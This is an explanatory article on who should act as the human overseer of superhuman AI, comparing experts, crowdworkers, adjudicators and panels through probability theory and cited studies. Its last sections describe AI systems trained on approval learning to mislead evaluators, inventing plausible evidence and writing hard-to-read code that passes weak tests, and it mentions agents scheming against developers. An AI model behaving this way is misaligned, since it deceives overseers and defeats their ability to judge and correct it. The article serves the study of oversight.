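# Who should serve as the human in the loop for superhuman oversight

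## The overseer's job and the four kinds of people who could do it

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person or group judges what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and their judgement is used to train the system, measure it or decide whether to approve its actions. This overseer is commonly called the "human in the loop". In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), the plan of a workshop for cognitive scientists, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in fields such as competition mathematics and coding, and that as this happens, the people who give feedback can no longer evaluate whether the output is correct, helpful or safe.

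The person who still has to give the feedback could be a specialist in the subject, a lay person working through an online platform, someone with a proven talent for weighing evidence, or a group whose judgements are combined. Which of them does the job best, and on which tasks, is largely an empirical question that researchers have only partly answered.

### Where human judgement enters

Suppose a doctor gives an AI system the forty-page record of a patient with heart failure and weak kidneys, and asks whether the patient's drugs should change. The system returns six pages containing a recommendation, dose calculations, trial citations and a discussion of risks. A cardiologist might need an hour to check the answer properly, and most other people could not check it without help.

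During training, the developer might have the system write two such answers and ask an overseer which is better. This is learning from human preferences, and the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overseer's choices by giving every answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the chance that the overseer prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

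P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. The developer fits the scores to many recorded choices and then adjusts the AI system until its answers score highly. The formula doesn't include the patient's health, so if overseers tend to choose a fluent answer with the wrong dose over a clumsy one with the right dose, fluent answers will score higher. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, also describes overseers who see too little. Someone who reads the six pages without the patient's record can't see everything that determines the answer's quality, and a reward model fitted to such choices won't account for what they missed. Too little time or attention can have the same effect even when the whole record is on the screen.

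In evaluation, the overseer uses the same kind of judgement to mark finished answers, and the developer or a regulator uses the marks to assess how good the system is. A wrong mark misleads whoever decides whether to release the system, but it does not train the system to repeat the error.

Approval becomes part of the job once the system can act. If it were connected to the hospital's prescribing software, it might propose halving a dose, and someone would have to confirm the change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, predicts in *Cognitive Science*, a chapter of its 2025 research priorities, that any costly action following from an automatic safety filter will eventually involve a person. By default, that person would watch a stream of actions that are nearly all harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one. An approver may also have to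 decide alone and in a hurry, whereas a developer can collect training judgements slowly and from thousands of people.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. AISI describes the shared idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgement is dependable. For the heart patient, an AI assistant could list the claims behind the recommendation and pair each with the relevant passage of the record. The overseer would then check the passages one by one. Another method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. A debater that wins by exposing mistakes has an incentive to find the wrong dose and point it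 out.

The better these methods work, the less the overseer needs to know. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that they can replace expertise altogether. He thinks it would be hard, for example, to use them to help average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, evaluate novel research in string theory. Current methods also assume that a single person can judge each subtask correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, question this assumption for "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect some of the subtasks to stay fuzzy, so that even experts disagree about them. Their example is deciding how much weight one experiment deserves as evidence that an AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly working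 against its developers. Splitting up the task still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how far that holds for safety research.

### The four candidates

A domain expert has professional training in the subject of the output, like the cardiologist in the example. A crowdworker is a lay person whom a developer or researcher pays by the task to judge outputs, usually through an online platform. A trained adjudicator is chosen for skill at weighing evidence and argument, or at applying a standard, and need not know the subject. An arbitrator who hears engineering disputes without being an engineer is similar. A panel is several overseers whose judgements are combined by vote, average or discussion. Its members can come from any of the other groups, so anyone who chooses a panel must still decide who should sit on it.

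Experts have the advantage of subject knowledge, but some questions need more specialisms than any one person has. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. If AI becomes advanced enough, other questions will need deeper knowledge than any human has, and on those even an expert is only a well-informed lay person. Skill at weighing arguments then matters more, because the overseer has to follow and test reasoning they could not have produced.

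A group of overseers is independent when its members make different mistakes, which lets them correct one another. Pfau (2026) argues in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that human science is trustworthy because separate groups err in different places and criticise each other's work, so the field does not depend on any individual's superb judgement. Hiring more people does not guarantee independence, since a hundred crowdworkers who consult the same chatbot may provide little more than one opinion. The 2023 survey of human feedback already noted that knowledge workers were increasingly passing their work to chatbots.

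The choice of overseer also depends on cost. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. Crowdwork can approach such volumes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) paid raters on the platform Prolific $15 for a session of about an hour, and in roughly a month 416 raters supplied 35,613 judgements, some with AI assistance. Nobody could hire cardiologists in those numbers or at that price, so experts have to be rationed. A cheaper overseer who is slightly worse on each question may still be the sensible choice for training, which needs many judgements, but the wrong one for approving a single dangerous action.

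### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a given dose will damage the patient's kidneys is a question of fact, with a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. But the patient has an authority the cardiologist lacks on questions of value, such as whether a longer life is worth daily dizziness.

Real tasks mix questions of fact with questions of preference. Irving and Askell imagine an AI debate about where someone should go on holiday. One debater says the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and the other answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, which anyone can check. In another version, one debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, which the traveller knows best.

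Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) go further in *Human-AI complementarity: a goal for amplified oversight*, claiming that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human values. After a reader objected, Bridgers narrowed the claim. People can misread their own values, or misjudge what follows from them in practice, depending on time pressure, their expertise and background, and the incentives they face. The final authority on a question can still answer it badly, so value questions also call for care in how overseers work.

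A further problem arises when the answer affects people other than the person who gives it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether an AI system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". On this view, choosing overseers is partly choosing whose interests the system will serve, and greater accuracy cannot settle that choice. Dropping raters who do arithmetic badly is harmless when the question is about doses, but on a question about euthanasia the same filter might remove one social group's views more than another's. Irving and Askell asked that anyone filtering judges check the filter for this kind of bias.

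Some questions fall between the two types. In a trust game, an experiment in which one player hands over money and a second decides how much to return, the proper amount to return may depend on the community's customs. Irving and Askell observe that earlier players could supply the correct answer if asked what the second player should do. The domain experts here are the members of the community, regardless of their education.

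### Testing an overseer without an answer key

The direct way to choose between candidates is to have them judge the same AI outputs and count how often each is right. This requires a reference answer that the tester treats as correct, and none exists for the work that matters most. Irving and Askell point out that if developers had a reliable source of truth, they would train the AI on it directly and would not need the overseer. Agreement among overseers is a poor substitute because people can agree on a mistake.

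Experimenters get round this by testing overseers on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the overseers do not. They treat the result as a guide to questions nobody can answer. Suitable questions are scarce. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty collections of test questions relevant to AI safety and ended with eight datasets. They required that at least 90% of the reference answers be correct, that those answers come from experts or curated answer keys, and that an AI model score below 70%. They rejected collections most often because AI already did too well on them, and rejected others because they relied on an AI grader that no human had validated. On the 3,957 remaining questions, the most common answer among three unaided crowdworkers was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the crowdworkers were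 right and Sonnet was wrong, so their judgement still provided information that the model's answers did not.

Even a clear answer key can depend on a value judgment. In one of the eight datasets, raters choose which of two replies better suits a conversation, and the reference answer is the original participant's preference, so a rater with different tastes counts as mistaken. The raters also saw less of the conversation than the participant had, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, so some of their "errors" may reflect missing context.

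### Irving and Askell's search for "superjudges"

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, asked social scientists who should judge. Their main example was debate, whose promise rests on the hypothesis that the most convincing argument a debater can offer a human judge is a true and useful one. Whether that holds depends on the judge. Debaters are rewarded for honesty if the judge abandons a prejudice once an opponent exposes it, but they learn to flatter the prejudice if the judge enjoys hearing it confirmed.

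On this account, debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Irving and Askell suggested, though they called it only an intuition, that there might be a threshold of ability above which debate corrects judges' errors and extends their reach, and below which it makes them worse. The range of ability between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. If the hypothesis is right, however, a modest difference between two candidates could decide whether the method works, so it would be risky to hire the cheaper one and expect the method to make up for the difference.

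Irving and Askell's model for finding good judges was the superforecaster, an amateur selected for top accuracy in a tournament of predictions about world events. Forecasting skill had proved measurable and lasting, and it improved with practice, so they suggested that researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. In a footnote they warned that subject knowledge may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate. They cited evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that professional political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. This possible gap between expertise and judging ability is the main argument for treating the trained adjudicator as a separate candidate.

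They set out seven questions for experiments:

- How good is a person picked at random, without training?
- Can a test tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without needing the true answers?
- Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
- Does training help, for example practice, peer review or lessons in mapping arguments?
- Which types of question do people answer well?
- Which rules of debate make the judge's task easier?
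- Do teams do better than individuals, and should they vote or talk?

Transfer between subjects matters most for the adjudicator. Researchers can certify a superjudge only on questions with known answers, but developers would then use that person on questions whose answers are unknown. Knowledge of one field often doesn't carry over to another. Irving and Askell hoped that skill at evaluating arguments might, but they had no data to show it.

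AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert had no way of noticing the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and that judge and the others who later read the transcript all identified the honest side. Irving and Askell did not offer these trials as real data. They also worried that judges would do better against human experts, who have little practice in lying, than against a skilled AI.

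### The UK AI Security Institute's version

Irving later worked at AISI, and by August 2026 he was chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of his public debate with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. AISI's 2025 priorities extend the 2019 questions to methods other than debate. AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, or to raters whose confidence matches their accuracy; whether pooling judgements or discussing them first improves training; and whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting fewer judgements. People can sometimes tell from tone or crispness whether a human specialist is trustworthy, even without knowing the field, and AISI asks whether AI systems give off comparable signals, which could help non-experts oversee them.

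The 2025 agenda makes the simplifying assumption that every output has a quality that is knowable in theory, so it treats the choice of overseer as a question of accuracy and sets aside disputes over values. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), an AISI paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, brings those disputes back. It argues that human judgement enters at every stage of making an AI system behave as people prefer, from curating data to supervising the system in use, and that researchers have studied the psychology of these judgements remarkably little. It names five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context; their values differ and conflict; their limited attention restricts how many outputs they can review; they have trouble with counterfactual reasoning; and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise.

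No single candidate addresses all five problems. Experts can help where verification needs expertise, but relying on them worsens the shortage of throughput, which crowdworkers can ease. A panel can represent contested values if its members really differ, and training might reduce an adjudicator's bias. None of the four is especially suited to the remaining problem, limited counterfactual reasoning, which is the difficulty of working out what would have happened had the AI acted otherwise. After approving the lower dose, the cardiologist can't compare the patient's outcome with what would have happened on the old one.

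## What probability theory says about one expert against many amateurs

Suppose a hospital asks eleven crowdworkers whether the dose an AI system recommends would damage a heart patient's kidneys. Each is right 60% of the time on questions like this, and a cardiologist is right 80% of the time. The oldest mathematical argument for trusting the crowdworkers is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

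### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so that one person's mistake gives no clue about whether anyone else is mistaken. Under these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters *n*, that chance is

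P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. Eleven voters need at least six correct votes. At *p* = 0.6 the chance of exactly six is 22.1%, of exactly seven 23.6%, and so on up to 0.4% for all eleven, and the total is about 75%. That is well above any single crowdworker but still below the cardiologist. It takes seventeen such voters to reach 80%.

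By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when voters are usually wrong. If each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters pushes the figure towards zero. Even a large crowd is therefore a poor choice for questions on which lay intuition tends to mislead. With more than two options, voters don't need to be right more than half the time. If they are independent and alike, the most popular answer becomes reliable in a large group as long as each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

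### How much an expert's vote should count

Majority voting wastes information when some voters are known to be better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that if votes are independent and the two options are equally likely at the outset, the best rule gives each voter a weight proportional to

log(p / (1 − p))

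and chooses the option with the greater total weight. The expression comes from betting odds. Someone who is right 80% of the time is right four times for every mistake, so their vote multiplies the odds on their answer by 4. A 60% voter multiplies the odds by 1.5. Independent votes multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

With natural logarithms, the cardiologist's weight is 1.39 and each crowdworker's is 0.41. Three crowdworkers who all disagree with the cardiologist have a combined weight of 1.22, so the cardiologist's answer should stand, though it has only a 54% chance of being right. If a fourth joins them, their combined weight rises to 1.62 and their answer becomes the more likely one, at 56%. Four amateurs outweigh the expert only when they are unanimous, which is rare when each is right 60% of the time. An ordinary majority vote still needs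 seventeen amateurs to do as well as the expert over many questions.

The formula gives zero weight to a voter who is right half the time. A voter who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side.

A panel of experts and amateurs can be more accurate than either group alone. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best members gives 90% accuracy. A simple majority vote gives 87.7%, because the weaker members sometimes outvote two experts who are right. The optimal weights give 92.7%, and are equivalent to following the two experts when they agree and letting the other three break the tie when they disagree.

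Small differences in skill can change the best rule. For three people with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to follow the third. If the first improves to 65%, simple majority becomes the best rule. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares these two rules for panels whose members' skills vary at random. Under its assumptions, following the most skilled member is far more likely to be the optimal rule than simple majority, especially in large panels. To use this rule, the organiser must be able to tell who the most skilled member is.

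### When voters make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption that real overseers are most likely to violate. A secret ballot stops crowdworkers from copying one another, but they all read the same answer, so one misleading trial citation can fool them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and gives shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and a noisy room as examples.

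Common causes can make a large crowd's majority wrong on some questions, even when they leave average accuracy unchanged. Suppose that 80% of questions are straightforward and each crowdworker has a 70% chance of answering them correctly. The other 20% are misleading, and each crowdworker has only a 20% chance of answering those correctly. Average accuracy is 60%, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But as the group grows, the majority becomes almost certainly right on the straightforward questions and almost certainly wrong on the misleading ones.

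| Number of voters | Majority accuracy if all questions are equally hard | Majority accuracy if one question in five is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 41 | 90% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, no number of crowdworkers can do better than the one cardiologist. A trial with eleven voters would hardly reveal this problem, because the two columns are almost equal at that size. The encyclopedia describes a version of the jury theorem with this kind of ceiling, in which the accuracy of an unlimited crowd equals the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

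For numerical estimates, such as a dose or a probability, statisticians have a convenient measure of the damage. Suppose *n* judges each give an estimate, their errors average zero and have the same variance *v*, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the average estimate is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

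m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.3, three judges are worth about 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, and a hundred are worth 3.26. The limit is 1/r, so no crowd is worth more than about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) established this equivalence between dependent sources and a smaller number of independent ones. The formula still overstates a crowd's value when the judges share a systematic error. If every judge overestimates the safe dose by 10 milligrams, the average is also 10 milligrams too high, but the correlation doesn't reflect this error because it is constant.

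A large panel of AI judges may contain few independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Measured against the majority answer of 100 human annotators, the models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes on the same kind of measure. Even crowdworkers who consult different chatbots could therefore provide hardly more than two independent opinions. Kohli estimates that panels of ten humans are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but those panels were simulated by drawing labels at random from a pool,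 so the estimate can't show how alike any particular people are.

The effective number should not be read as a limit on majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which analyses collective decisions, gives the example of voters who sometimes all copy one shared opinion and otherwise vote independently. If they copy one time in six and each is right 60% of the time, their votes have a pairwise correlation of 1/6, and an unlimited crowd is right 93% of the time. The crowd that faces one misleading question in five also has 60% average accuracy and a pairwise correlation of 1/6, yet it stops at 80%. The same correlation can thus come with very different ceilings, depending on whether the shared mistakes happen at random or always on the same kind of question. (Mistakes of the second kind are also the ones an AI can learn to exploit if developers train it on the crowd's approval.)

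Dependence can help if people's weaknesses complement each other. In an example by Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time on average, but their majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. When voters fall into like-minded groups, Shapley and Grofman suggest finding the best rule within each group and then treating the group as a single voter, weighted according to its accuracy.

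### Experts who trained together

Experts can share errors, just as crowds do. Cardiologists attend similar medical schools, read the same journals and follow the same guidelines, so a flaw in a guideline will mislead most of them at once. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model how closely two experts' opinions match. The match is closer when the pieces of information available to them are correlated with one another, when there are more pieces, and when both experts weight them similarly. It is looser when the experts distinguish more sharply between important and unimportant information, or apply their own rules inconsistently. Similar training would mainly affect the weights, but the correlation within the information turned out to be central. Hiring cardiologists from different schools will therefore do little to reduce their shared errors if they must all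 work from the same record.

Broomell and Budescu also collect correlations between opinions from earlier studies: 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The formula for effective judges needs correlations between errors instead. High agreement does not show how common shared mistakes are, since two excellent doctors will often agree simply because both are right.

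Shared training weakens the case for a second expert. If the errors of two equally good experts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates gives an error variance only a tenth lower than that of one expert alone. If the second person is instead an amateur whose errors have twice the variance but are uncorrelated with the expert's, the reduction is a quarter. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result by Robin Hogarth, who found in 1978 that adding experts is more valuable when they lower the group's average correlation than when they are just the most accurate ones left. The amateur's advantage disappears if he or she has picked up the same misconception from a newspaper summary of the guideline.

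### Estimating reliability without reference answers

These weights depend on knowing how often each person is right. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for estimating this when the correct answers are unknown. The method starts with provisional answers, usually the majority votes, and uses them to estimate how often each person makes each kind of error, such as calling a harmful dose safe or a safe dose harmful. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to people who make fewer errors, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

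This is possible because patterns of agreement carry information about accuracy. Take a simplified version with two equally common answers and a single accuracy for each person. If two people with accuracies p₁ and p₂ make independent mistakes and agree on a fraction a₁₂ of questions, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three people there are three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies:

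(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose an 80% expert and two 60% amateurs judge a large set of answers. The expert agrees with each amateur 56% of the time, and the amateurs agree with each other 52% of the time. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.12 × 0.12 / 0.04 = 0.36, so 2p₁ − 1 = 0.6, which gives the expert's accuracy as 80% without an answer key. The same agreement rates would also arise if the expert were right 20% of the time and the amateurs 40%, so choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that people are generally better than chance.

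Shared mistakes cause the more serious failure. Suppose the two amateurs consult the same chatbot and now agree 90% of the time, but are still right only 60% of the time. The expert still agrees with each of them on 56% of questions. Under the same equations, the expert's estimated accuracy is now 57% and the amateurs' is 95%, because the method treats the amateurs' agreement as evidence of skill. Weights based on these estimates would give the expert almost no influence, even though the expert is the most accurate of the three.

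Published results fit this account. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation of five skilled annotators, five mediocre ones and two who were usually wrong, all voting independently. Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points, or by 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two bad annotators. Kohli's nine AI judges made strongly correlated mistakes, and with their votes the method scored 70.7% on the main set of sentence pairs, below the 72.0% of a plain majority. On another dataset it scored 89.5% against the majority's 88.7%, but recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

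Past performance is a safer guide where it exists. *Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2011) bases its aggregation rule on voting records, because the optimal weights require information about expertise that organisers usually lack. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes another option for image labelling, which is to spend part of the budget on questions with known answers. This would expose the two amateurs with the chatbot if the chatbot is as unreliable on the test questions as on the real ones. That is doubtful for superhuman tasks, because the questions with known answers will tend to be easier.

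### Few costly labels or many cheap ones

Suppose one judgement from the cardiologist costs as much as 41 from crowdworkers. The table shows that when the task is to approve a single prescription, 41 independent crowdworkers are right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the cardiologist. If one question in five is misleading, the crowdworkers only match the cardiologist. If the cardiologist's judgement costs only as much as ten from crowdworkers, the cardiologist is more accurate than the ten, with or without misleading questions.

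Fewer crowdworkers are needed to replace an expert when the aim is to find out which of two AI systems is better overall. Individual verdicts don't all have to be right, because random errors average out across items. The errors do shrink the apparent gap between the systems, multiplying it by 2p − 1, which is 0.6 for the expert and 0.2 for a crowdworker. The number of items needed to detect a small gap grows with the inverse square of that factor. About nine crowdworker labels, each on a different item, therefore match one expert label, compared with seventeen for approving a single answer.

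So the cheap labels should also be spread out. Three crowdworkers voting on the same item are right 64.8% of the time, but judging the systems this way takes about 37% more labels than asking one person per item. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) found in practice that one worker per item needed the least labelling effort to decide between two systems. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt showed theoretically that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, large budgets can favour labelling more items over relabelling the same ones.

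This reasoning fails if the crowdworkers' errors favour one system. If they prefer fluent answers and the worse system is more fluent, extra labels only increase confidence in the wrong winner. A few expert labels are then more useful than any number of crowdworker labels, if only to detect the bias.

A mixed strategy starts with cheap labels and adds more where they conflict. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* proposes collecting labels on each example until confidence in the combined answer passes a threshold, up to a fixed maximum. One could send the remaining disputes to an expert. This catches random errors, which cause disagreement, but misses unanimous mistakes. When Kohli's nine AI judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. One could also send the expert a random sample of unanimous verdicts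 to estimate how many are wrong.

Buck Shlegeris points out in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people could often understand an AI's action if they spent long enough on it, and that the difficulty is doing so for very many actions. So developers must decide how much human labour to spend on each action. If more capable models learn more from each training label, Shlegeris suggests, the best approach might be to produce far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

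### Specialists who can only rule things out

Money does not solve the problem if no single expert can do the task. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists which answers they can rule out. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues show that, with enough of these negative answers, we can measure an AI system's accuracy even without a full set of correct answers.

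The procedure needs multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask that person whether the correct answer is in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

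Let A be the AI's accuracy and h the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. When the AI is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this was the one ruled out is 1/(K − 1). So

h = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)h

With K = 4, suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 1,000 questions and the AI picks the ruled-out option on 100 of them. Then h = 0.1, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. The paper writes the same estimate as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q = 1 − h is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option. Here q = 0.9, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Using the 90% avoidance rate itself as the measure of accuracy would overstate how often the AI is right.

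A negative label carries less information than a full one. Matching the precision of one full label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A negative labels, which is about 3.9 in the example. With sixteen options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71. In small samples, the estimate from negative labels can fall below zero. Yin and colleagues therefore combine it with the estimate from any available full labels, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

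They tested the method on existing question sets and simulated the specialists' answers from the answer keys. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the negative labels alone gave an accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from full labels. On 496 Japanese financial reports sorted into sixteen industries, accuracy was 10.8% with negative labels and 19.4% with full labels, with a typical standard deviation of more than 16 points. The researchers also used the negative labels to score designs in an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed handmade designs on three sets of questions.

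The estimate is unbiased only if the specialist is chosen at random. Asking people to name the most plausible wrong answer instead would bias it, because an AI's mistakes tend to fall on plausible answers. The specialists must also be right when they say no. Suppose that in the four-option example each specialist fails to recognise 10% of the cases in their own field. An AI that is 70% accurate would then appear to be about 64% accurate, because it would lose credit for correct answers that a specialist had wrongly ruled out. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that fields may overlap, and they point to existing techniques for handling such labels.

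The format is too restrictive for the heart patient's case. The patient has a failing heart and weak kidneys, so the case belongs to two fields, and neither the cardiologist nor a kidney specialist can truthfully rule out their own. The question of which drugs to change also has no fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be recast to fit. When a service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can be asked whether the fault is theirs. Even then, the method yields an average over many questions. That average can help a developer evaluate a system, but a single "not my field" leaves K − 1 possible answers, so it is rarely enough to approve any one of them.

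## Why shared mistakes matter most when an AI is trained on its overseer's approval

Calculations about crowds and experts usually assume that the mix of easy and misleading questions is the same whoever is judging. Training on approval changes that mix, because the AI learns to produce more of whatever its overseer approves, including any wrong answers. The overseer's accuracy before training can therefore be a very poor guide to how safe the trained system will be.

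### How training concentrates an overseer's errors

Suppose an AI system writes many answers about the heart patient's drugs, and each round of training increases the share of the kinds of answer that the overseer approves. In a simplified model, each round multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

Suppose that before training, 30% of answers are correct, 65% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but convincing, perhaps because they cite a real trial that doesn't support the dose. The overseer approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the convincing ones.

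| Training rounds | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Answers approved | Overseer's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 38% | 86% |
| 10 | 78% | 22% | 91% | 71% |
| 50 | 29% | 71% | 94% | 29% |

The plainly wrong answers soon disappear. The share of correct answers peaks at about 83% after three rounds, then falls while approval keeps rising. The overseer still judges each kind of answer exactly as before, but the overseer's accuracy drops from 86% to 29% because most of the answers they now see are ones that fool them.

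An overseer who is right only 60% of the time, but whose mistakes are random, approves 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong answers of either kind. After ten rounds, 96% of the answers are correct and the share is still rising, so this overseer trains a better system than the more accurate one does. The result in this model depends on whether any kind of wrong answer earns more approval than a correct one. In practice, training may stop early or never come across the convincing mistakes, and developers often penalise large departures from the original model, which slows the drift.

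Random mistakes therefore matter less in training than systematic ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how debate might support an argument that an AI system is safe. Systematic human error is a weak point of that argument.

### More convincing without becoming more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a passage of several thousand words. Another ten evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they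 could write and run tests.

The researchers compared language models before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. They trained the reading model once with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar answers, and once with a reward model fitted to the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot comparison site. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because the students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

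| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

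The models' correctness barely improved. On the first reading task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. Its wrong programs often passed those tests, even though the tests had played no part in its training. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

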